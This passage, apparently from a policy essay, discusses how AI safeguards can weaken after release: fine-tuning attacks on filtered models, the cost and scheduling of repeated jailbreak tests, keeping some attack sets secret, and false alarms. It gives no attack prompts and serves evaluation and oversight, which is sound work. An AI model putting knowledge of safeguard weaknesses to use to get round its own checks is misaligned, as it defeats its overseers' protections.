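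An attacker needs suitable training data as well as money, and Maiwald and colleagues note that some people may currently lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. If coding agents can increasingly supply that skill, as GovAI argues, a durability result from 2025 could be too optimistic in 2027 even though the model's weights are identical. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them outright. Filtering still seems worth doing, since it only slightly reduces the model's other abilities and may stop people who aren't very determined. But developers can't promise that a filtered model will stay safe after release.

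### Repeating the tests

For closed models, the obvious remedy is to repeat the tests. If a safeguard fails at a random time, monthly tests will find the failure after about two weeks on average, and annual tests after about six months. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example promises to respond within a month of seeing the danger, so it couldn't rely on annual tests.

Rerunning automated attacks is fairly cheap. Judging by FAR.AI's headline costs, its random search used about $3,700 in API charges for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeating both searches every month would cost around $100,000 a year, plus staff and grading. UK AISI has released a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimates are precise enough, which could reduce the computing needed.

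Expert attacks are harder to repeat because few people have the necessary skill, though their hours may not cost much. Tests that use inside information also need the developer's cooperation each time. An institute that tested every small safeguard update this thoroughly would have little time left for new models.

FAR.AI shares successful jailbreaks privately with the affected companies so they can fix the vulnerabilities. If testers then repeat the same attacks, a company could improve its score by blocking those attacks without getting better at stopping new ones. Testers can replace the attacks, but then a change in the score might come from the new attacks rather than from changes in the safeguards. The best solution is probably to keep some attacks secret and reuse them, add new ones in each round, and report the two groups separately.

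Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a safeguard never changes and the tester compares it with the launch result each month at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 per cent, assuming the comparisons are independent. A tracker should therefore rerun the test after a surprising result before reporting a decline.

FAR.AI promises to update *AI Security Leaderboard* as developers release new models. On that schedule, it could have missed the August change to Fable 5's biology classifier, because no new model came with it. Outside testers may not know that a developer has changed a safeguard on its servers unless the developer announces it.

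Developers know when they change something, so they are best placed to start a new test, but they also have the strongest reason to delay a bad result. Anthropic's programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, lets researchers keep submitting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. That could provide continuous testing, although the company reviews the submissions itself. Anthropic has also promised that when it builds new safeguards in response to significant jailbreaks, it will share them with the US government for independent testing, but it hasn't promised that the results will be public.

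It would be better if developers published a dated record of every significant safeguard change, and independent testers reran a standard set of attacks after each one and published the results without needing approval. Developers could pay into a common fund so that no tester depended on the company it was testing. One-off expert investigations would still be necessary, because an automated test can show that a safeguard has weakened without revealing the cause, and can miss attacks that only a patient expert would think of.
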